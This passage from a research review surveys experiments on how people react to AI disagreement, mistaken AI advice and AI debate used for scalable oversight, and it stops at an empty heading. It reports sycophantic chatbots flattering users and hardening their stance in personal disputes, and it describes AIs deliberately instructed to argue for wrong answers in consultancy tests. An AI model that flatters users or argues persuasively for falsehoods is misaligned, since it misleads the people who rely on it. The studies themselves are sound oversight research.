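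The experiment also shows how easily a researcher could mistake other effects for backfire. Wu and colleagues count any movement against the AI's position as a deviation, even when the AI *agreed* with the participant, who then became less sure. Deviations followed 22.7% of hedged answers, compared with about 17.5% of both neutral and emphatic ones. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim might well drop to 80% on hearing an AI support it with "I'm not sure, but possibly". This drop would count as a deviation, even though the person was reacting to weak support rather than resisting a challenge.

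### Which reactions each experiment could detect

| Study | Discounting | Less confident, same choice | Reversal | Backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Only as a lack of average change | On average, through certainty ratings | Not from extremity alone | Yes, on average |
| Tamura and colleagues | Unchanged ratings, on a coarse scale | No, they measured confidence only once | Yes, but not how many the AI caused | No |
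| Wu and colleagues | Unchanged ratings, on a fine scale | Yes, as a shift that stops short of the midpoint | Yes, but not compared with no AI | No |

If Rathje and colleagues measured extremity as distance from neutral, as is usually done, their measure would count a person who went from strongly supporting gun control to strongly opposing it as equally extreme. Their control group, which talked about pets, still makes theirs the best test of backfire among these experiments. If disagreement had generally hardened people's views, the challenged group would have become more extreme than the control group, but it became less extreme. A minority could still have become more extreme.

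Tamura and colleagues could not have detected backfire because their measure of how far ratings moved ignored direction. A person who went from 5 to 6 after reading a case for a lower rating counted the same as one who went from 5 to 4. Wu and colleagues recorded direction but had no comparison group without AI.

Atamer and colleagues' result is about average confidence, so it could equally mean that people generally discounted the AI's disagreement or that some became less sure while others held their views more firmly.

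### When it is reasonable not to change one's mind

A person who keeps their view after a chatbot disagrees may be reasoning well. Because the chatbot was assigned to disagree, its disagreement is not evidence in itself, and only the parts of its reply that are new to the person can count as evidence.

Old arguments can do harm if people count them twice. Suppose the woman has already considered her thin savings and lowered her odds in favor of leaving her job from 8 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the chatbot brings up her savings, she should stay at 80%. If she halves her odds again, she falls to 67% by counting the same fact twice. Most people with firm views on gun control have heard the main arguments on both sides, so a short challenge without new facts gives them little reason to change their views. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues fits this explanation.

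A familiar argument can still deserve a response if the person had forgotten it or never took it seriously. Neither Tamura and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues recorded which arguments participants already knew. Researchers could ask people to list the best points against their own view, then have an AI either repeat those points or add one they missed. People who hold firm when the AI only repeats their points may be reasoning correctly, but they are discounting evidence if they hold equally firm after hearing a new point that is sound and relevant.

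This argument may justify holding firm when an AI disagrees, but it doesn't justify being influenced more by the AI's agreement, which Atamer and colleagues also found. If an AI's reply contains no information, its agreement should have no more effect than its disagreement.

If the AI's opinion *is* informative, disagreement should usually have the larger effect, because it is more surprising. Suppose the woman is 80% sure of a checkable answer and thinks the AI is equally likely to be a good judge, right 90% of the time, or a useless one, right half the time. Her confidence should rise to 90% if the AI agrees and fall to 63% if it disagrees. People who gain confidence from agreement but lose none from disagreement are therefore making a mistake whether or not the AI's opinion is informative. Atamer and colleagues' result only suggests that people do this, because one effect can be statistically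 significant and another not, even when the two don't reliably differ in size.

### What people think of an AI that disagrees

Disagreement has a clearer effect on people's opinion of the AI. In Atamer and colleagues' experiment, participants found the disagreeing AI more machine-like and less worth consulting. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered disagreeable chatbots highly biased and sycophantic ones unbiased, although the researchers had made both biased.

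Some loss of trust is reasonable. The woman in the example above has good grounds for thinking she is right, so when the AI disagrees with her, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is a good judge from 50% to 34%. But the same reasoning would mislead her if her confidence were unfounded, and it doesn't justify regarding an AI that always takes her side as neutral.

Disagreement may also make people think harder about personal problems. Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular chatbot with its default settings. Lee (2026) reports in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that people liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies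 and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Longer replies are a sign of effort, but people can also put effort into defending their existing beliefs, as participants facing a human devil's advocate did in Nemeth's experiments.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on interpersonal disputes, with 1,604 participants. In the first, participants considered hypothetical disputes in which most human judges thought the user was in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the user. In the second, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic AI considered themselves more in the right, and were less willing to repair the relationship, than those who dealt with a less sycophantic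 one. The researchers also noticed that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, though that perspective is often the information missing in a dispute.

A difference between those two groups could come from flattery raising people's sense of being right or from pushback lowering it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which also looks at longer exposure, addresses this by adding a neutral AI that presents several perspectives without taking a side. Two of its studies also include a challenging AI, so researchers can measure the effect of disagreement separately from the absence of flattery.

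## Experiments on mistaken AI advice and outsourced judgment

When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice from an AI. In most of these experiments, the AI offers an answer whether or not the person already has one, and is not asked to find fault. The results are still relevant to critique because people may accept a mistaken objection for the same reasons they accept a mistaken answer.

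### Wrong answers about films

Marcoccia and colleagues wanted questions that an AI would reliably get wrong, so they asked about small visual details from films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. People rarely write about such details online, and language models learn mostly from online text. Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, got these questions wrong almost every time. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were often right but all failed on the hardest question.

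Each participant got six questions and could answer "I don't know" to any of them. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to reply to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%.

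The third experiment, with 812 people, added confidence ratings from 0 to 100. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 55% | 29.6 |
| No AI, money | 21% | 33% | 46% | 37.7 |
| AI, no money | 1% | 10% | 89% | 75.9 |
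| AI, money | 2% | 17% | 81% | 73.5 |

Without AI or money, people were well calibrated on average. Their confidence was about 30, and 28% of their answers were right. With AI, they were about 66 points overconfident. A rise in confidence isn't a fault in itself. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also became more confident on the tasks with correct answers, but their errors shrank.

People without AI or money got 34% of the questions they attempted right, and people with AI got 10% right. The AI led people to guess at questions they would otherwise have skipped, but some people must also have given a wrong answer from the AI in place of a right one they knew or could have worked out.

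When paid according to their answers, people consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they got more right. But they hardly ever said "I don't know", although this would have paid better. Under the payment rule, an average participant would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and 38 cents with it, while someone who always said "I don't know" would lose nothing.

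In the last two experiments, the researchers reminded people of the payments at every question. The reminders raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI, but only from 2% to 8% in one experiment and from 1% to 7% in the other. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people followed it much as they had when they chose to ask. Across all the groups that had no money at stake and were scored for accuracy, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

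Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. A person who expects to get a third of the questions right should follow any source she thinks is right more often, and many people's experience of chatbots would lead them to think a chatbot is. The experiments are better evidence of how much harm overreliance can do than of poor reasoning by the people who overrelied. They also don't show whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

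### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, a concept close to outsourced judgment. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand a particular job to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking about the problem.

Their three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short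 justification either way.

In the first experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access got 71.0% right when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% without AI, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

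The 80% figure overstates how often the AI caused people to answer wrongly, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give unaided. Based on the published rates combined, people followed the AI's advice on about 42% of the questions it got wrong, but their accuracy on those questions was only 14 points lower than without AI. So in perhaps a third of these cases, people would have answered correctly without the AI. In the rest, they would probably have been wrong anyway, and the AI confirmed the mistake.

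Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. In their first experiment, even an AI that was right half the time raised overall accuracy from about 46% to 51%. If people treated a worse AI the same way, it would lower accuracy only if it was right less than about 36% of the time. More worryingly, people followed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones, so whether they gained or lost depended largely on the quality of the AI.

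Across the three experiments, when people consulted the AI and its answer was wrong, they adopted it 73% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 20% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7% of the time. With a 30-second limit per question, the share who rejected the AI's answer and answered correctly dropped to 6%. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, whereas trust had no detectable effect on reversals in Tamura and colleagues' moral dilemmas.

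Marcoccia and colleagues made "I don't know" their main outcome because, they note, Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people withheld an answer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of studies of wrong AI answers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) caution that nobody has yet established whether the AI advisers that organizations offer make people less careful than ordinary search or other sources do. Shaw and Nave compared AI help with no help, so their results leave open whether people would follow a wrong textbook or a wrong friend just as often.

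### Dismissing or accepting a contradiction

People also reject advice that would have helped them. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers and used the advice less than they could have. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favor of their first impressions and accept wrong suggestions that fit what they already think.

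A 2026 experiment in *Decision Support Systems* shows that advice can affect people even when they reject it. Salvador (2026) describes the experiment in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld had 440 people play a money-sharing game. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much to give, predicted how much the other player had given and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had set above or below the prediction. Participants' confidence fell after they saw the estimate, most of all among those who rejected it.

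This pattern is reasonable, because someone who moves to the AI's estimate no longer disagrees with it, while someone who keeps her own prediction now knows of an opinion against it. But part of the difference may come from who chose to reject the advice. Among people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved toward the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of the more confident. If people who rejected the advice started out more confident, their confidence also had more room to drop. Everyone received advice, so confidence might have dropped somewhat just because people rated it twice.

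The fall in confidence seems to contradict the large rises in the film and reasoning experiments. The difference is probably because players in the money-sharing game had already committed to a prediction, so the AI's estimate always challenged it, whereas many people in the film experiments had no idea what color the turtle was and the AI gave them an answer to believe.

Whether people accept AI advice that contradicts them may depend on how well they think they understand the situation. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments by Domenico di Prisco and Silvia Dello Russo. When events matched people's expectations, they tended to dismiss an AI suggestion that contradicted them, often assuming the AI was malfunctioning. After something unexpected happened, they assumed the AI was right and that they had failed to understand it. When they couldn't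 explain its suggestion, they were more likely to accept it blindly, especially if it was clearly wrong or absurd.

So people can rely too little on a kind of message in one situation and too much on the same kind in another, and the message's quality may have little to do with which occurs. Di Prisco and Dello Russo add that AI systems are more likely to be wrong in rare circumstances, which is when people are most willing to believe them. Conversely, someone who asks an AI to test a plan that seems to be going well is likely to dismiss a sound warning when she could most easily act on it.

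### From advice to critique

An AI's answer is an objection only when it contradicts something the person already believes. The money-sharing experiment was designed to create such contradictions, and di Prisco and Dello Russo studied contradictory suggestions, so both studies concern critique. The film and reasoning experiments concern advice in general. In those two, nobody recorded what participants thought before they saw the AI's answer. It contradicted what some of them thought and confirmed what others thought, and many had no answer of their own yet.

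Using those results to predict how people respond to critique assumes that people give up an answer they already have about as easily as they accept one when they have none. This is plausible for people who are unsure, like Jones and colleagues' students, who usually gave up right answers when an AI argued against those answers. The assumption is doubtful for people with firm views, such as the more confident players in the money-sharing game.

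The inference also depends on people being able to adopt an objection as easily as an answer. They can when a question has only two options, because an objection to one is a recommendation of the other. But if a chatbot tells the woman with the startup plan that the firm depends on a single customer, she still has to work out what that means for her plan. Because she asked for objections, she also has a reason to discount them that someone asking a factual question doesn't have.

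All of this suggests that the film experiments overstate how readily people would follow a mistaken critic. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same AI answer, half before they commit to their own answer and half after.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to commit themselves first is one form of cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that interrupt people to make them think before they go on. Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on nutrition decisions in 2021. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that it reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

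More recent experiments show that answering first only weakly protects people from mistaken AI advice when they are unsure of their answer. Jones and colleagues' students all committed to an answer before the AI argued against it. The less confident players in the money-sharing game also answered first, yet nearly half of them moved toward an estimate that contained no information. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so deciding first may still have helped somewhat.

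The technique could also lead people to reject more good advice. A doctor who has written down a diagnosis may want to defend it, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* lists anchoring on first impressions among the reasons doctors dismiss correct suggestions. The technique takes time too, which people under a tight deadline may not have. A practical benefit is that it records what staff thought before and after they saw the AI's answer, so their employer can count corrections and harmful reversals.

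### Questions in place of answers

Questions don't give people an answer to copy, and in a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, they helped people spot flawed reasoning better than explanations did. Ghosh and colleagues tested questions on longer writing tasks, which 214 people did with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before deciding whether the draft was ready to use, one group answered questions about the hidden assumptions in the AI's plan, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

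The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load, the mental effort the task demanded. Adding the other exercise, imagining a different step, brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless rated that exercise as more helpful, so a designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the less effective version.

Lower overreliance doesn't by itself show better judgment, because people who rejected every draft would never accept a bad one. The number of good drafts people reject matters just as much. The questions were also about the AI's plan rather than the participant's own, so they helped people criticize a machine, as did the devil's advocate that challenged RiskComp. Expecting the same benefit when a chatbot questions a user's own plan assumes that people examine their own assumptions as willingly as a machine's.

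### Evidence without a verdict

Another proposal, called evaluative AI, would have the system present evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims each from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and its degree of certainty, and could open two documents that the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

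Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right or whether it was certain. They used the documents less when the AI gave a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and people who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

The AI's verdict was always visible, so this experiment doesn't show how people would do with evidence alone. In a small pilot that came closer to testing this, the researchers first asked people to judge whether each claim was true, with no time limit. After three sessions, they noticed that people often read the documents and ignored the AI. They then changed the task and set a limit of five minutes per claim, partly to make people pay attention to the AI. People with enough time may therefore not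 need a verdict, though reading the evidence takes longer than accepting an answer.

Outside such experiments, many people don't open the AI's sources. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. Overreliance was lower when the AI listed sources, perhaps more because respectable sources reassured people about good answers than because the contents helped people check them. Explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that explanations alone can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong answers.

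An AI that gives no verdict still influences people through the evidence it chooses. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people found the rule far less often when the default chatbot chose the examples than when the examples were random.

### Warnings, rewards and feedback

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, but a general one seems to do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, that tested a warning meant to lower trust in AI-generated information. According to Blanchard and colleagues, such warnings made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly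 reduce the influence of the particular false information they read.

Vicente and Matute (2026) had more success in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In three experiments set in a medical context, participants who were warned adopted less of an AI's bias. Specific warnings may work better than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of three kinds of task in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately.

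The best evidence that people can learn to be selective about AI advice comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%).

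| Share of questions answered correctly | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

But rewards and feedback raised accuracy without AI by even more. As a result, wrong AI answers lowered the rewarded group's accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, and the control group's by about 12. Averaged over right and wrong AI answers, the rewarded group got 63.3% of questions right with AI available, about the same as without it, while the control group gained about 7 points. The figures without AI are less precise than the others because they rest on a single question per person. The results suggest that people who are trying hard gain little from an AI that is right only half the time, and that its wrong answers can still mislead them.

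Shaw and Nave always combined the reward with the feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped. In the film experiments, money without feedback raised the share of right answers among people with AI by only 5 to 7 percentage points. If feedback produced most of the improvement, the remedy will be hard to use outside a laboratory, because someone has to know the right answer soon after each decision. The woman who is thinking of joining a startup, for example, may wait years to learn how her choice turned out.

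## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

Someone who can't check an AI's answer can have a second AI argue against it and then judge between the two. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Later researchers mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a judge decides. This comparison shows the effect of adding an opponent.

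### Why debaters should expose each other's errors

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to mention whatever damages the other's case. The traveler learns both facts without having known to ask about passports.

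A debate can also settle a question whose answer would take the judge far too long to check alone. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. The debater must also say how many primes fall in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

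In complexity theory, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in the class NP with help from one expert, because the answers to these problems are quick to check once someone supplies them. If two opposing experts argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is probably much larger.

With human judges, all this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as a question for experiments. The debaters they imagined choose their own answers, may agree with each other, and learn from many verdicts that honesty wins. In the experiments with human judges, which are simpler, one debater always has to defend a wrong answer, and the AI debaters follow instructions without having trained on earlier verdicts.

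### From no gain to a clear gain

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help readers who had only limited time with the story. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments. Judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds and 74.8% of the time without any arguments, a difference that could easily be chance.

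Those judges could look for the answer in the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. The debaters, mostly students from a university debate team, could read it and reveal short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies (p = 0.04).

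When GPT-4 argued in place of the students, debate had no advantage (78% against 80%). One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at lying. When it argued alone for a wrong answer, judges chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human consultant did the same.

Michael and colleagues also studied the human sessions in which judges chose wrongly. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistakes after debate, the honest debater had left out important evidence. With more skillful experts, judges should find it harder to get evidence out of dishonest consultants, and honest debaters should leave out important evidence less often.

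*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with better AI debaters. The strongest debater, GPT-4 Turbo, drafted each argument 16 times, and a model chose the most persuasive draft. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If people respond the same way, then as AI systems become more persuasive, one-sided critique will become riskier and debate more useful.

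But these judges had almost no beliefs to correct. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a 45–55% chance of being right. The experiments show that debate can get experts to reveal facts the judge doesn't have, but not whether it helps people who have already made up their minds.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

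The claims the judges rated were narrower than these general views. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. This is true, but someone who strongly supports masks might reject it. Each judge rated a claim true or false, went through three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and then rated the claim again. The AI could cite reliable and misleading sources, and judges had to rely on what it told them about them.

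Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. These figures understate how often judges gave up a right answer, because they include sessions in which the judge started out wrong. Judges started right and stayed right in another 55.6% of debate sessions and 40.5% of consultancy sessions. Judges who started right therefore switched to a wrong answer in about 13% of debate sessions (8.6/(8.6 + 55.6)) and about 36% of consultancy sessions (22.9/(22.9 + 40.5)). Readers can use the published counts to do the same calculation for skeptics and for switches from wrong to right.

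| Judges and procedure | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Skeptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Skeptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

Debate corrected about as many wrong answers as consultancy did. Its advantage came from the right answers that judges kept.

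Skeptics improved with both procedures, and the 4.7-point difference between their final scores with the two procedures was not significant (p = 0.2). These results do not establish that debate helps people with mainstream views more than it helps skeptics, because the difference in how much it helped the two groups was not significant in a statistical model that allowed for several judgments by the same person (p = 0.13).

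Debate also improved calibration. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, where they would have done better by always saying 50%, which scores 0.25.

The comparison has a serious weakness because Rahman and colleagues did not assign people to the procedures at random. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and probably more careful. They started only slightly more accurate (63.2% against 61.4%), so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19. But careful people may be better at holding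 on to a right answer when someone argues against it, which is where debate had its advantage.

### Less familiar technologies

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided practice effects by having each participant judge only one exchange. They collected judgments from 507 people on ten technologies that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 was the debater and consultant.

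One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The right answer was that the government banned them, and the wrong one was that it paid for research and then gave up. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can reject that reply without knowing anything about American policy.

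Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). Among 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Yet average confidence, on a 100-point scale, rose more with consultancy (from 57 to 73) than with debate (from 58 to 68).

The debate group started at 41% accuracy, ten points below the consultancy group, which makes debate look better than it was. The debate group had more wrong answers to correct. With two options per question, its accuracy would also have drifted up toward 50% if its members had just guessed again, and the experiment had no group that reconsidered without help. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is not clearly better than guessing or the consultancy group's 48.8%. A gap of nine points could easily be chance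 in groups this small.

Rates of correction and harmful reversal give a fairer comparison, because each counts only the people who could have made that change. With debate, 19 of the 54 people who started wrong corrected themselves (35%), and 4 of the 38 who started right switched to the wrong answer (11%). With consultancy, 16 of 39 corrected themselves (41%) and 18 of 41 switched to the wrong answer (44%). If the consultancy group had started at 41.3% accuracy, like the debate group, and changed its answers at the same rates as before, it would have risen to about 47%. The different starting points therefore explain part of the contrast, but debate would still have finished about ten points ahead.

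This is the same pattern as in the COVID-19 study, with similar rates of correction and far fewer reversals after debate. It is more convincing because it appeared in two experiments with different weaknesses. One weakness of Carro and colleagues' work is that they dropped about a quarter of the roughly 690 people they recruited, some for failing a question about what they had just read. They also seem to have run the debate and consultancy experiments as separate studies, with average pay of £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

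People's general beliefs still mattered after the debate. Among those who started with a mistaken view of the technology, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, which was still worse than chance. Among those with the right general view, it rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. They got 58.4% right, close to the 57.6% for people who answered the debated question, and the researchers conclude from this that the benefit appears to transfer. But the interval for the difference runs from 15 points better on the related question to 13 points worse, so the benefit could have transferred fully or hardly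 at all. The 58.4% was also not significantly better than guessing.

### Voting and discussion after a debate

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might be more reliable than one judge. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three after the experiments. Members of a group had read the same debate, and the group's "vote" was the answer that at least two of them had given. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to the answers of more confident people, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The two figures from after the debate were the highest final scores in the study. Weighting by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority.

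The same 216 people improved by 13 points as individuals and by 19 points as groups of three. Much of the extra gain from voting is arithmetic. If three people are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, their majority is right only about 43% of the time. Voting can therefore add to the benefit of a debate that has already helped, but it would increase the harm if a debate misled most of its readers.

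Discussing a debate with other people did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people were 52.0% accurate before reading a debate, 63.0% accurate after reading it, and 62.2% accurate after discussing it for three to ten minutes. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 during the discussion. A second set of participants discussed the debate with two AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and their confidence also rose by five points. People who have all read the same debate have few private facts to share, unlike members of a hidden-profile group, who each hold some information the others lack.

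Before any discussion, more confident people were still more likely to be right. Of those who had read a debate on the question they answered, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. Only about a quarter of people were that confident. An organization could act on confident verdicts and investigate the rest, as long as it records people's verdicts and confidence before they discuss the question.

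Replacing the human judges with AI ones has given mixed results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. These models knew most of the answers beforehand, so they had less to learn from the debates than people did.

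### What an opponent adds to a critic

In consultancy, the consultant supports what the judge already thinks half the time, so consultancy is not quite the same as AI critique. Rahman and colleagues report separately on the sessions in which the consultant argued against the judge's first answer. In those sessions, judges corrected 75% of their wrong answers when the consultant was right and reversed 51% of their right answers when it was wrong. Across all debate sessions, judges corrected 45% of their wrong answers and reversed 15% of their right ones.

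A debate corrects fewer of a judge's errors than a lone critic who is right, but does much less harm than a lone critic who is wrong. By the break-even formula for corrections and reversals, a critic that always opposes the judge helps only people who start below about 60% accuracy, while debate helps those who start below about 75%. The judges in these sessions started at about 63%, which is why their accuracy fell when the consultant opposed them and rose when they heard a debate.

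This comparison favors debate, because a consultant with a randomly assigned side is wrong half the time. A chatbot that argues for the answer it believes should be right more often. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that judges who start at 63% would finish at about 70%, the same as after debate, if the consultant were right about 70% of the time, and at about 80% if it were right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that the consultant's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, and that people respond to a sincere consultant as they did to one assigned a side.

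Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested what happens when the AI is usually right. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The AI answered three of the four correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Everyone could question the AI, but only half first read its arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments finished with 73% right, and the rest with 69%. The arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's answer every time.

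Reading both arguments made people more cautious. On average, their odds on the AI's answer roughly tripled during the experiment, while the other group's rose about fivefold. This caution helped on the questions the AI got wrong, where they were more accurate than the other group (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not planned that analysis. But they were worse calibrated than the other group, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329. Two equally long arguments can make a question seem open when one answer has much better support.

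Debate therefore seems most useful when people have no good way to tell how reliable an AI is, or when they have told it which side to take. If the woman with the startup plan asks a chatbot only for objections, it acts like a consultant assigned to oppose her. Asking a second chatbot to answer those objections would give her some protection against dropping a sound plan. If she asks a factual question that the AI nearly always gets right, a debate would add an argument for the wrong answer that she would not otherwise have heard.

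### When debate should fail

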